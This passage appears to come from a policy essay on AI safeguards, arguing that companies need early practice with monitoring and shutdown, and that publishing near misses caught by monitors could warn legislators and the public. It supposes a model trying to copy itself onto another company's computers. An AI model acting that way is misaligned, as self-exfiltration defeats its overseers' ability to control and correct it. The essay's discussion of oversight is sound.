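Waiting to use safety tools is also risky because organisations need practice with them. Staff have to learn which alarms matter, engineers have to find the gaps in their monitoring, and someone has to get used to switching off a profitable system. If this takes a year, a company that waits until its AI is dangerous will spend that year with protection that doesn't work properly. It may also misjudge when to start, since it can't be sure how capable its systems are.

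If companies publish what their safeguards catch, they can prevent incidents and still give the public much of the warning about the danger. If monitors stop a model that is trying to copy itself to another company's computers, legislators can learn from the attempt even though it failed. Embedded evaluators could confirm the company's account, and the state laws that require companies to report serious incidents could cover near misses too. A near miss will probably alarm people less than a real disaster, so publishing near misses doesn't fully answer the thermostat argument.
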